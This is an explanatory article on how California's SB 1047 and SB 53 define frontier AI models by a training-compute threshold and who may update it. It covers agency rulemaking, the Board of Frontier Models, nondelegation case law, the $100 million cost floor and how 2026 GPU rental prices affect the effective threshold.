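# Updating California's definition of a frontier AI model: agency rulemaking in SB 1047 and annual advisory review in SB 53

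## Which AI models the bills cover, and who may change the answer

The California Legislature has passed two bills to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He signed its narrower successor, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. Both bills address very large-scale harms, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge.

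Both bills define which models and companies they cover mainly by a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. This threshold goes out of date quickly, and the bills differ over who may change it. SB 1047 required a state agency to revise it by regulation every year. SB 53 requires a state department to advise the Legislature in a yearly report, but only a new law can change the threshold.

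### What the number counts

The AI models these bills address are very large collections of numerical values, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used in the whole training process.

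That total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, which at its rated speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 of these chips busy for a year. Legislative staff have mixed up the two quantities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that committee members had before them at a hearing, gives SB 1047's threshold for models as 10^26 operations "per second" rather than in total. A machine that fast would have a million times the minimum capacity of a "computing cluster" under SB 1047.

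### Why legislators count operations

Legislators use compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and greater ability makes a model more useful to malicious users. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these links is perfect, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A specialised biological model can need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose one. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose 2024 paper they answer, was more sceptical of the proxy and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete.

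Heim and Koessler still favor using training compute, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the total in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to escape the law generally ends up with a weaker model, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Tests of what a model can do measure danger better, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and later tests to decide which precautions a developer must take.

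This argument supports SB 1047 more than SB 53. Several of SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, so a developer would have had to know beforehand whether the bill applied. Most of SB 53's duties begin when a developer releases a model or later, and by then other measurements are available.

### Why a fixed number dates

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, estimates fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that a threshold of 10^26 operations probably captured no existing model. At fourfold growth, a threshold just above the largest run in one year is about a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26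 operations by the end of 2028, with 148 at the 95th percentile. The same forecasting model gives 23 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, though reproducing a past count is easier than predicting one four years ahead. If the median is roughly right, a rule meant for the few leading models will cover dozens, many of them well behind the leaders by then. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim.

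Meanwhile, the compute required for a given level of capability is falling because researchers keep finding better designs and training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall per year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, after two years it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 at the threefold rate and less than 3 × 10^22 at the sixtyfold rate. At either rate, a model trained with that much compute would fall outside a law that still set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

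Because that range is so wide, nobody can say how fast a threshold should come down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate directly by finding newer models that match an older one's capabilities with less compute. The reductions range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper warns that the data are few and the method "quite unreliable". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an earlier, lower estimate of 2.83-fold a year and questions what such figures measure. It argues that two changes in how developers build and proportion their models could explain most of the gain between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at large scale. If so, part of the apparent progress depends on budgets that grow every year, and a small developer on a fixed budget would see less of it than the headline rates suggest. That would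 give a legislature somewhat more time to lower the threshold, but would not justify leaving it unchanged.

The growth of the largest models is a reason to raise the threshold, so that the law covers only the leading ones, while gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it, so that the law keeps covering models of a given capability. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold may also be worth raising because chips get cheaper, which brings developers with less money under the law, and because society may get better at coping with a capability that once looked alarming. The right correction depends on whether the law should track the leading models or a fixed level of danger, which is at least as much a political choice as a technical one.

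### Statute, regulation and recommendation

A statute is a law that the Legislature passes and the Governor signs, so changing a number in one ordinarily requires another bill to go through the same process. A regulation is a rule that an agency adopts under a power granted by statute. It binds companies much as a statute does, but the agency can change it without a new vote of the Legislature, as long as it stays within that power. A recommendation binds nobody. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, notes that updates recommended in the report SB 53 requires take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

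When California took up the question, the usual practice was to let an executive body update the compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 attached reporting duties to the same figure of 10^26 operations and told the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations and directs the European Commission to amend that figure as technology develops. SB 1047 took the same approach, while SB 53 keeps the decision with the Legislature.

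### What each bill covers

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models within scope | "Covered models": more than 10^26 operations in training, at a compute cost above $100 million | "Frontier models": general-purpose ("foundation") models with more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Duties of every developer in scope | Safety protocol, means of full shutdown, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Short transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days |
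| Extra duties of larger companies | None | Above $500 million in yearly revenue: a published safety framework, which the company must follow, and summaries of its risk assessments |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation that causes or threatens serious harm, 30% for later ones; damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for the larger companies only |

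SB 1047's two conditions for coverage applied only to the model. A developer whose model met both would have had to put cybersecurity protections and a written safety protocol in place before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have been the developer of a new covered model.

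SB 53 has no cost condition. It applies to "foundation models", defined by their broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks, so it does not cover a specialised model, however much compute the developer uses. SB 53 also counts compute differently, adding any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer to the original training run. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024, arguing that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and that remeasuring the total for every version would be burdensome.

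A person who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a short report that gives a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

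The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a developer can become subject to the heavier duties at the start of a year without training a new model. A start-up with a highly capable model but little revenue would have only the lighter duties. If it never published its report, it would not face the $1 million penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers.

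### The sequence of events

- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes it, and afterwards convenes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel under three academic and policy leaders.
- 17 June 2025: the Working Group publishes its final report.
- 5 September 2025: the Assembly amends SB 53, by then eight months old, into the form that becomes law. It passes the bill a week later by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress.
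- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, a date that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules, records.
- 1 January 2027: the deadline for the Department of Technology's first report to the Legislature.

SB 1047 never took effect, so no California agency issued a threshold under it. Readers can judge the power it would have given an agency to update the definition only from the bill's text and the record of agencies elsewhere with comparable powers.

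## SB 1047: an agency ordered to revise the compute threshold

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 defined a covered model in section 22602(e) of the Business and Professions Code. Section 11547.6 of the Government Code directed the Government Operations Agency to keep that definition, including its compute threshold, current. The agency is part of the Governor's administration and oversees the state's own technology, purchasing and staffing. The Governor appoints its secretary.

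### How the numbers would have changed

Until the end of 2026, the bill would have set the compute thresholds at 10^26 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. From 1 January 2027, the agency would have set both thresholds by regulation, but it could not have changed the accompanying dollar conditions.

Section 11547.6 provided that the agency "shall issue regulations" updating the two numbers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. In a California statute, "shall" normally creates a duty. An agency that still thought 10^26 was right could presumably have kept it, but only by adopting a regulation to that effect. If the agency failed to act, anyone with a stake could have asked a court to order it to.

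Under SB 1047, if the agency had adopted no regulation before 1 January 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. This fallback covered only the first regulation. A regulation normally lasts until an agency amends or repeals it, so if the agency had set a number for 2027 and then neglected its yearly duty, the 2027 number would have stayed in force rather than reverting to 10^26.

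The wording left a small gap because the fallback ended when the agency "adopted" a regulation, but no regulation could take effect until a separate body, the Board of Frontier Models, approved it. If the agency had adopted a number in December 2026 and the Board had not approved it until March, it is unclear which number would have applied in between. A court would probably have kept 10^26 in place, since the fallback was meant to prevent a gap.

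The agency could not pick numbers freely. The updated definition had to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". It also had to apply to models that pose a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. In writing each regulation the agency had to take into account:

- the compute used to train covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
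- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community, meaning developers who release their models for others to download and modify.

The agency would have had little evidence about dangerous covered models, although such evidence sounds the most useful of these. The bill did not assign anyone to identify the models. A developer that discovered an unreasonable risk could not have released the model, and it would have reported incidents to the Attorney General rather than to the agency. Because the evidence had to concern covered models, the agency could have considered a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations only under the broader heading of scientific literature, even though such a model would have been the strongest evidence for lowering the threshold.

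Federal thresholds would have been even less help to the agency. In January 2025, almost two years before the agency's first deadline, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 could still have counted as an international standard, and it would have favored a lower number.

### Compute and nothing else

The agency could not have replaced compute with another measure. Section 11547.6 required the updated definition to contain an initial compute threshold and a fine-tuning compute threshold, and section 22602(e) provided for no other test. If researchers had found by 2028 that scores on a virology exam predicted danger far better than training compute did, the agency could have cited those scores as a reason to change a threshold. It still could not have covered a model because of its score or its number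 of users.

The argument that "shall contain" set only a minimum, leaving room for additional conditions, is weak. An agency may not use a regulation to enlarge the statute it is carrying out, and the statute defined a covered model by compute and cost alone. It also referred to "the" initial compute threshold, in the singular, so a separate, lower threshold for biological models, for example, would have been hard to defend.

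This restriction mattered less than it may seem to, because some duties began before training, when there was no trained model whose capabilities a developer could test. A capability test could have governed the duties that applied at release, but the bill used one definition for all duties.

The fine-tuning threshold was meant to determine who was responsible for a modified model. If fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer would remain responsible. Legislative staff doubted that this was the right place to draw the line. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), though the staff warned that the leak might be unreliable. OpenAI's own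 documentation suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By that comparison, a customer could start to alter the model with about one 65-millionth of the original training data, while the original developer stayed responsible for changes made with almost 3 × 10^25 operations.

The comparison shows that the threshold was arbitrary, but it does not show where the threshold should have been. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can change a model's tone or remove some of its refusals, but that is far from teaching it to design a pathogen. The staff expected more evidence to emerge about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, and gave that as a reason to let an agency revise the figure. The final text limited the effect of any revision by adding a $10 million condition for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on a few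 hundred examples costs far less than that, so it could not have made a company the responsible developer, whatever number the agency chose.

### The Board of Frontier Models

Every regulation under section 11547.6, including the yearly rules for outside audits, needed the Board's approval, as did the agency's guidance on preventing critical harms. The Board could reject a proposed threshold but not set one itself, so a rejection would have left the existing threshold in place.

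| Appointed by | Members |
|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One from the open-source community; one from the AI industry; one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | Two, with no stated qualification |

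The Governor would therefore have chosen five of the Board's nine members, as well as its executive officer and the secretary of the agency that drafted the regulations. Senate confirmation limited that control only at appointment. Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. The same section required them to be free of outside influence and barred them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. That requirement is in tension with dismissal at will, since a member whom the Governor can dismiss at any time has a reason to listen to the Governor even without instructions.

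No Board member could have a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board", when appointed or while serving. Read strictly, that ruled out anyone with shares in a company that trained covered models, and probably anyone with a stake in a firm that audited them. The industry seat would have been awkward to fill, because the people who know most about frontier training usually hold stock in the companies that do it. The Governor would have had to find someone from a smaller or related business, or someone willing to sell their shares. The bill itself did not stop members from joining a developer after leaving the Board.

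Section 11547.6 placed the Board inside the Government Operations Agency. It made the Board independent of the Department of Technology, which is part of the agency, but not of the agency itself. The department approves and oversees the state's information technology projects, and earlier drafts of the bill had placed the regulator there.

### From the Frontier Model Division to the Board

The requirement that an agency revise the threshold took shape over the summer of 2024. The bill initially gave no agency power over the threshold, because its first definition of a covered model was meant to stay up to date automatically.

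| Version | How coverage could change | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Automatically, by comparing a model's performance with that of models trained above 10^26 operations in 2024 | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
| 5 June | Only by a new law; the Division could publish guidance | The same |
| 3 July | Yearly regulations from 2027 | The Division, now in the Government Operations Agency under a five-member Board |
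| Final text, August | Yearly regulations from 2027 | The agency itself, with the approval of a nine-member Board |

The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Read literally, "in 2024" would have limited the first part to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an early draft, described the phrase as a drafting leftover that Senator Wiener had agreed to remove. The year stayed in the second part, where it set the level of performance that brought a model under the bill.

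This test would have covered models that reached the same performance with less compute, so the law could have kept up with efficiency gains without new regulations. But developers would have had to predict before training how a model would score, with only industry practice and standards bodies to guide them on which benchmarks mattered. Coverage also could only have widened, because a model that matched the leaders of 2024 would still have counted in 2030, even if its performance was ordinary by then.

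On 5 June the California Legislature removed the performance test and added the condition that a model's compute cost more than $100 million. That left the definition with a fixed number that only a new law could change. The bill gave the Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' safety certificates, until July 2026 to issue guidance on information relevant to deciding whether a model was covered, and required it to review the guidance at least every 24 months. The guidance could help developers apply the definition but could not change it.

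About two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the power to change the threshold, in amendments for the hearing on 18 June. The staff gave reasons for moving it in either direction. The leading models at the time were trained with about 10^25 operations, and the staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Better data and design might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous, in which case the threshold should fall. If 10^26 models proved harmless and developers were training others with a thousand times as much compute, it should rise, if only to keep the Division from being overwhelmed.

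The committee gave the Division power over which models the law covered but reduced its power over what the law required of them. Under the June text, developers had to implement all of the Division's applicable guidance, which made the guidance close to binding. The amendments required developers only to consider it. This partly addressed the worry that one office would control everything, and the committee also created the Board, then with five members, to supervise the Division.

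The California Legislature's 3 July text, *CA SB1047*, kept this structure, in which the Division would review developers' certificates each year, publish anonymised incident reports and charge fees to cover its costs. In mid-August Wiener removed the Division from the bill. Under the amendments that the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August, developers would send their safety documents to the Attorney General instead. The duty to revise the threshold passed to the Government Operations Agency, and the Board grew to nine members. Renumbering in the California Legislature's 22 August text suggests that the conflict-of-interest rules and the eight-year limit were added last, a week before the final vote.

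Abolishing the Division left the power to update the threshold intact but reduced the information and money available for using it. The Division would have read every certificate and incident report before setting the threshold. The final version of section 11547.6 gave the agency no right to see what developers sent the Attorney General, so it would have worked largely from the redacted protocols and audit reports that developers had to publish. The agency also lost the fees, so it would have had to write a technically demanding regulation every year with no income set aside for it.

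The test for the number changed as well. In the June and July drafts, the updated definition had to apply to models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm. By the end of August, it had to apply to those posing "significant risk". "Greatest" is a comparison, so the threshold would have risen as the leading models grew, and older models would have fallen below it. "Significant" describes a level of danger, and a model can pose a significant risk even when many others pose a greater one. The earlier drafts had left unclear whether the law should follow the leading models or a fixed level of danger, and the final text used a fixed level of danger.

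### Unelected officials, capture and overreach

In June, the committee quoted letters from trade associations that complained of vague duties, heavy penalties and regulatory uncertainty. The letters addressed the bill as it stood before the committee added the update power, so they did not criticize that power. The committee's own staff raised the accountability problem, writing that their amendments let the Division determine both which companies fell under the bill and how strictly to enforce it.

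That charge is serious because the threshold decided which companies had to meet the bill's requirements and could face its penalties. Legislators who widen such a law must answer to voters at the next election, while officials at the Government Operations Agency are unelected and little known to voters.

The staff replied that the agency's discretion was "considerably constrained" by the required standard and by a cost condition that only the Legislature could change, and that the Board would ensure transparency and public participation. The August amendments addressed the objection better, though Wiener made them for other reasons. They gave the Attorney General, an elected official, sole charge of enforcement, so nobody both set the compute threshold and decided whom to sue. The agency's only remaining role in enforcement was through its rules for auditors.

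The Legislature could still overrule any number by passing a bill, as defenders could also point out, but the Governor could veto that bill to defend his own administration's regulation. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the industry they regulate, was a limited danger on paper. One of the Board's nine seats went to industry, and its holder could not own a stake in a regulated company. A State-created board of this kind would also normally have to meet in public. The greater risk was that the agency would rely on companies for its evidence. Developers know how much compute they used and what their models did in testing, and an agency without access to the confidential filings would have learned much of this from the companies' own submissions. The bill's safeguards also protected the agency much less from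 the Governor than from companies. A Governor who wanted a lenient threshold could appoint the agency's secretary and remove five members of the Board.

SB 1047's dollar conditions were a strong protection against the usual form of overreach, in which an agency lowers the threshold until it catches ordinary businesses. No regulation could have covered a developer that spent less than $100 million on compute to train a new model, or less than $10 million to fine-tune a covered one. The bill had no comparable limit on raising the threshold. A threshold of 10^28 operations might have left the law covering no models for several years, and the only obstacle in the text was the requirement that the definition apply to models posing significant risk. A court could have enforced that requirement, but judges tend to defer to agencies on technical estimates, and the agency could have found an expert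 who thought existing models were safe.

The bill also had no transitional rule for models already trained. If the agency had lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, a model trained the year before with 7 × 10^25 operations, and at sufficient cost, would apparently have become a covered model on the day the regulation took effect. Its developer would have been too late to write a safety protocol before training, but could have arranged audits and reported incidents from then on. A sensible regulation would have exempted the developer from the other requirements, but the bill left that decision to the agency.

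### Would the courts have allowed it?

The complaint about unelected officials is also a legal argument. California's constitution vests the power to make laws in the Legislature, and the courts do not let legislators give that power away. The leading case is *Kugler v. Yocum*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. Firefighters in Alhambra had proposed an ordinance to pay them at least the average of what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra's officials objected that this would let other governments set their city's wages. The court disagreed, reasoning that adopting the ordinance would itself settle the basic policy of parity with Los Angeles, and that Los Angeles's reluctance to overpay its own firefighters would protect Alhambra against abuse. The court added that it would strike down a law on this ground only if legislators had totally abdicated,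 by failing either to make the basic policy decisions or to ensure that others carried them out as made.

Six years later, in *Clean Air Constituency v. California State Air Resources Board*, the court said that a delegation is unconstitutional only if the Legislature leaves fundamental policy to others or fails to give adequate direction for carrying out that policy.

A challenger to SB 1047 would have argued that the most fundamental policy choice in a regulatory law is whom it regulates, and that after 2026 the statute no longer set the compute number that decided this. The argument has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with *Kugler*. The whole point of Alhambra's ordinance was the actual wage, and the court let outsiders determine it. The Legislature decided far more in SB 1047. It defined the harms, the duties, the penalties, the kind of measure and the minimum spending, and it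 directed that the law should reach models posing significant risk. The agency would only have set two numbers consistent with those decisions.

California's chemical warning law is a closer parallel. Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, requires businesses to warn people about substances that cause cancer, with civil penalties for those that don't. Findings by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a World Health Organization body based in France, can put a chemical on the state's list. When California moved to list glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup products, the company argued that relying on the agency's findings handed lawmaking to foreigners. A state appeal court rejected the claim in 2018, in *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*. If an international panel may in effect decide which products need a warning, a state agency with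 an express standard to follow may surely decide how much compute brings a model under a safety law.

The bill gave the agency looser direction than the staff's phrase "considerably constrained" implies. It did not say how much risk was significant, and it set neither a floor nor a ceiling on the compute number. It listed things to consider but did not rank them, so an agency faced with a European threshold of 10^25 and industry submissions asking for 10^27 would have had little help in choosing a number. California courts have accepted as much latitude in other laws. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the state Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a mediator set the terms of a first contract when a farm and a union fail to agree on one. A lower court had thought the law gave the mediator too little guidance, but the Supreme Court considered a list of factors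 and the availability of review sufficient.

Safeguards matter a great deal in delegation cases, and the makeup of the Board of Frontier Models would have helped in defending SB 1047. Courts have applied the nondelegation doctrine most strictly where the people given the power stood to gain from it. In 1953, in *State Board of Dry Cleaners v. Thrift-D-Lux Cleaners*, the California Supreme Court struck down minimum prices fixed by a board drawn mainly from the dry-cleaning trade. The Board of Frontier Models would have had one industry member and a ban on financial interests, and the public could have commented on each regulation and challenged it in court.

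The text would probably have survived a nondelegation challenge without much difficulty. The change from "greatest" to "significant" risk strengthened it by leaving the agency to estimate a danger rather than choose between two purposes for the law. No court ruled on SB 1047, and a judge troubled by the lack of upper and lower limits could have disagreed, but the decisions since *Kugler* offer a challenger little support.

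A company would have had a better chance suing over a particular regulation. *Clean Air Constituency* is also a useful precedent for that kind of suit. The Air Resources Board had postponed a programme of smog-control devices for older cars because of the 1973 fuel shortage, and the court held that it had no authority to do so because the Legislature had not made fuel supply a ground for delay. By the same reasoning, the Government Operations Agency would have been open to challenge if it had raised the threshold to keep AI companies from leaving the state, since competitiveness was not among the purposes in section 11547.6.

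If a court had struck down the delegation itself, most of the law would probably have survived. The bill was severable, so its other provisions would have remained in force, and the statutory definition applied unless the agency had adopted a valid regulation. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until the Legislature changed it.

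## The cost floor the agency could not change

The Government Operations Agency could not change SB 1047's dollar conditions in its yearly revisions. These were $100 million of compute for training a new model and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered one. When compute was cheap enough that these conditions determined which models were covered, the agency could narrow the law's reach but not widen it.

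### What the $100 million measured

SB 1047 counted only the cost of compute, not salaries or data. Its final text priced compute at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A company that owned its chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them, and a discount from a cloud provider would not have exempted a model. Price changes after training began would not have affected a model's status.

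From 1 January 2026 the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, $100 million would have become $103 million in 2026 and about $116 million in 2030. The adjustment would have tracked the prices of consumer goods and services, such as food and housing, but not the price of compute. If chip rents had stayed flat while other prices rose 3% a year, the amount of training needed to reach the floor would also have risen 3% a year.

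### Deriving the effective threshold

Let A be the agency's compute number, F the cost floor and p the price of one operation. A training run of C operations costs C × p. The bill covered a model only if C was greater than A and C × p was greater than F. Dividing the second condition by p turns it into a condition on compute, C greater than F/p. A model meets both conditions only if its compute exceeds the larger of the two quantities:

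effective threshold = the larger of A and F/p

A single operation costs very little, so prices here are in dollars per 10^18 operations, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip performs in 20 minutes of training. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million, and the two conditions coincide. The table shows what happens at other prices if the agency keeps its compute threshold at 10^26, halves it or triples it.

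| Price per 10^18 operations | F/p | Threshold with A = 10^26 | With A = 5 × 10^25 | With A = 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| $0.25 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |

At $0.50 per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered any model trained with less. Halving the compute threshold from 10^26 would have had no effect, and raising it would have mattered only above 2 × 10^26. At $0.25, even tripling it would have changed nothing. At any price below $1, SB 1047 was no more flexible than a fixed statute for anyone who wanted wider coverage, because lowering the $100 million floor would have taken a bill.

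If compute had cost more than $1 per 10^18 operations, the agency would have had a little room to lower the threshold. At $2, the lowest threshold it could have set was 5 × 10^25 operations. The bill's reference to international standards gave it reason to consider the European Union's figure of 10^25, but matching that figure would have required a price of $10.

The bill required cloud companies to check customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, so a fall in compute prices would also have reduced the number of customers they had to check.

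### Fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the cost floor was $10 million and the initial compute threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations. At about $0.33 per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys that much compute. At $1, it buys only 10^25 operations, so the compute threshold decides coverage, and the agency could have cut it to a third without the floor limiting the effect. The floor therefore constrained the agency much less for fine-tuning than for new models.

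The June print of the bill made anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than a quarter of its original compute responsible for the modified version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the fraction with 3 × 10^25 operations and no cost condition. Amendments in mid-August added the $10 million threshold. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the threshold "permanent" and said it protected open-source developers. A person also had to spend the whole amount personally, so nobody would inherit obligations from fine-tuning that others had done earlier.

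The August amendment seems to have left a mistake in the text. The original developer had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", which in the June draft included any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text kept that limit but also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that a customer fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the rules on derivatives did not apply to it. At prices below about $0.33 per 10^18 operations, no fine-tuned copy could have been a derivative, because even the largest run allowed would have cost less than $10 million. A court might have read the clause according to its evident purpose. Either way, developers would have had to test for risks from later modifications.

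### What 10^26 operations cost

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer has to calculate the cost per operation. The developer multiplies the chip's rated speed by the share of it that training achieves in practice, converts the result to operations per hour, and divides the hourly rent by that figure.

In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's rated speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so he assumed they reach 40% of that speed. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $69 million, or $0.69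 per 10^18 operations. Clark multiplied the total by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failures, which gave $104 million. For the older A100, which cannot use 8-bit arithmetic in this way, he got $119 million before any allowance for bugs and failures.

10^26 operations cost around $100 million before the Legislature wrote that amount into the bill. Most people in 2024 expected the cost to fall. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post on the June amendments, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the cost of 10^26 operations would drop below $100 million within the year, and noted that Clark expected Nvidia's next chips to be much cheaper to use.

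Rents have since gone up. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report using data from the firm Silicon Data, says the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to close to $3 by August, and the newer B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. A Korean report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips and cites higher prices from the trading platform Ornn. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The top of the range is one provider's on-demand list price, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

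The next table converts these rental prices using Clark's assumptions for the H100. The B200 figures use a rated speed of 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second and the same 40%. The table leaves out the allowance for failures and the first inflation adjustment, which would have raised the last column by about 3%.

| Chip and source of rent | Rent per hour | Price per 10^18 operations | Compute that $100 million buys |
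|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Clark, March 2024 | $2.00 | $0.69 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $0.95 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| H100, Ornn, September 2026 (정) | $3.28 | $1.14 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $1.23 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| H100, on-demand list, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $1.56 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| B200, Silicon Data, August 2026 (*Какая амортизация GPU?*) | $5.50–5.80 | $0.85–0.90 | 1.1–1.2 × 10^26 |
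| B200, Ornn, September 2026 (정) | $6.75 | $1.04 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| B200, on-demand list, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $8.50 | $1.31 | 7.6 × 10^25 |

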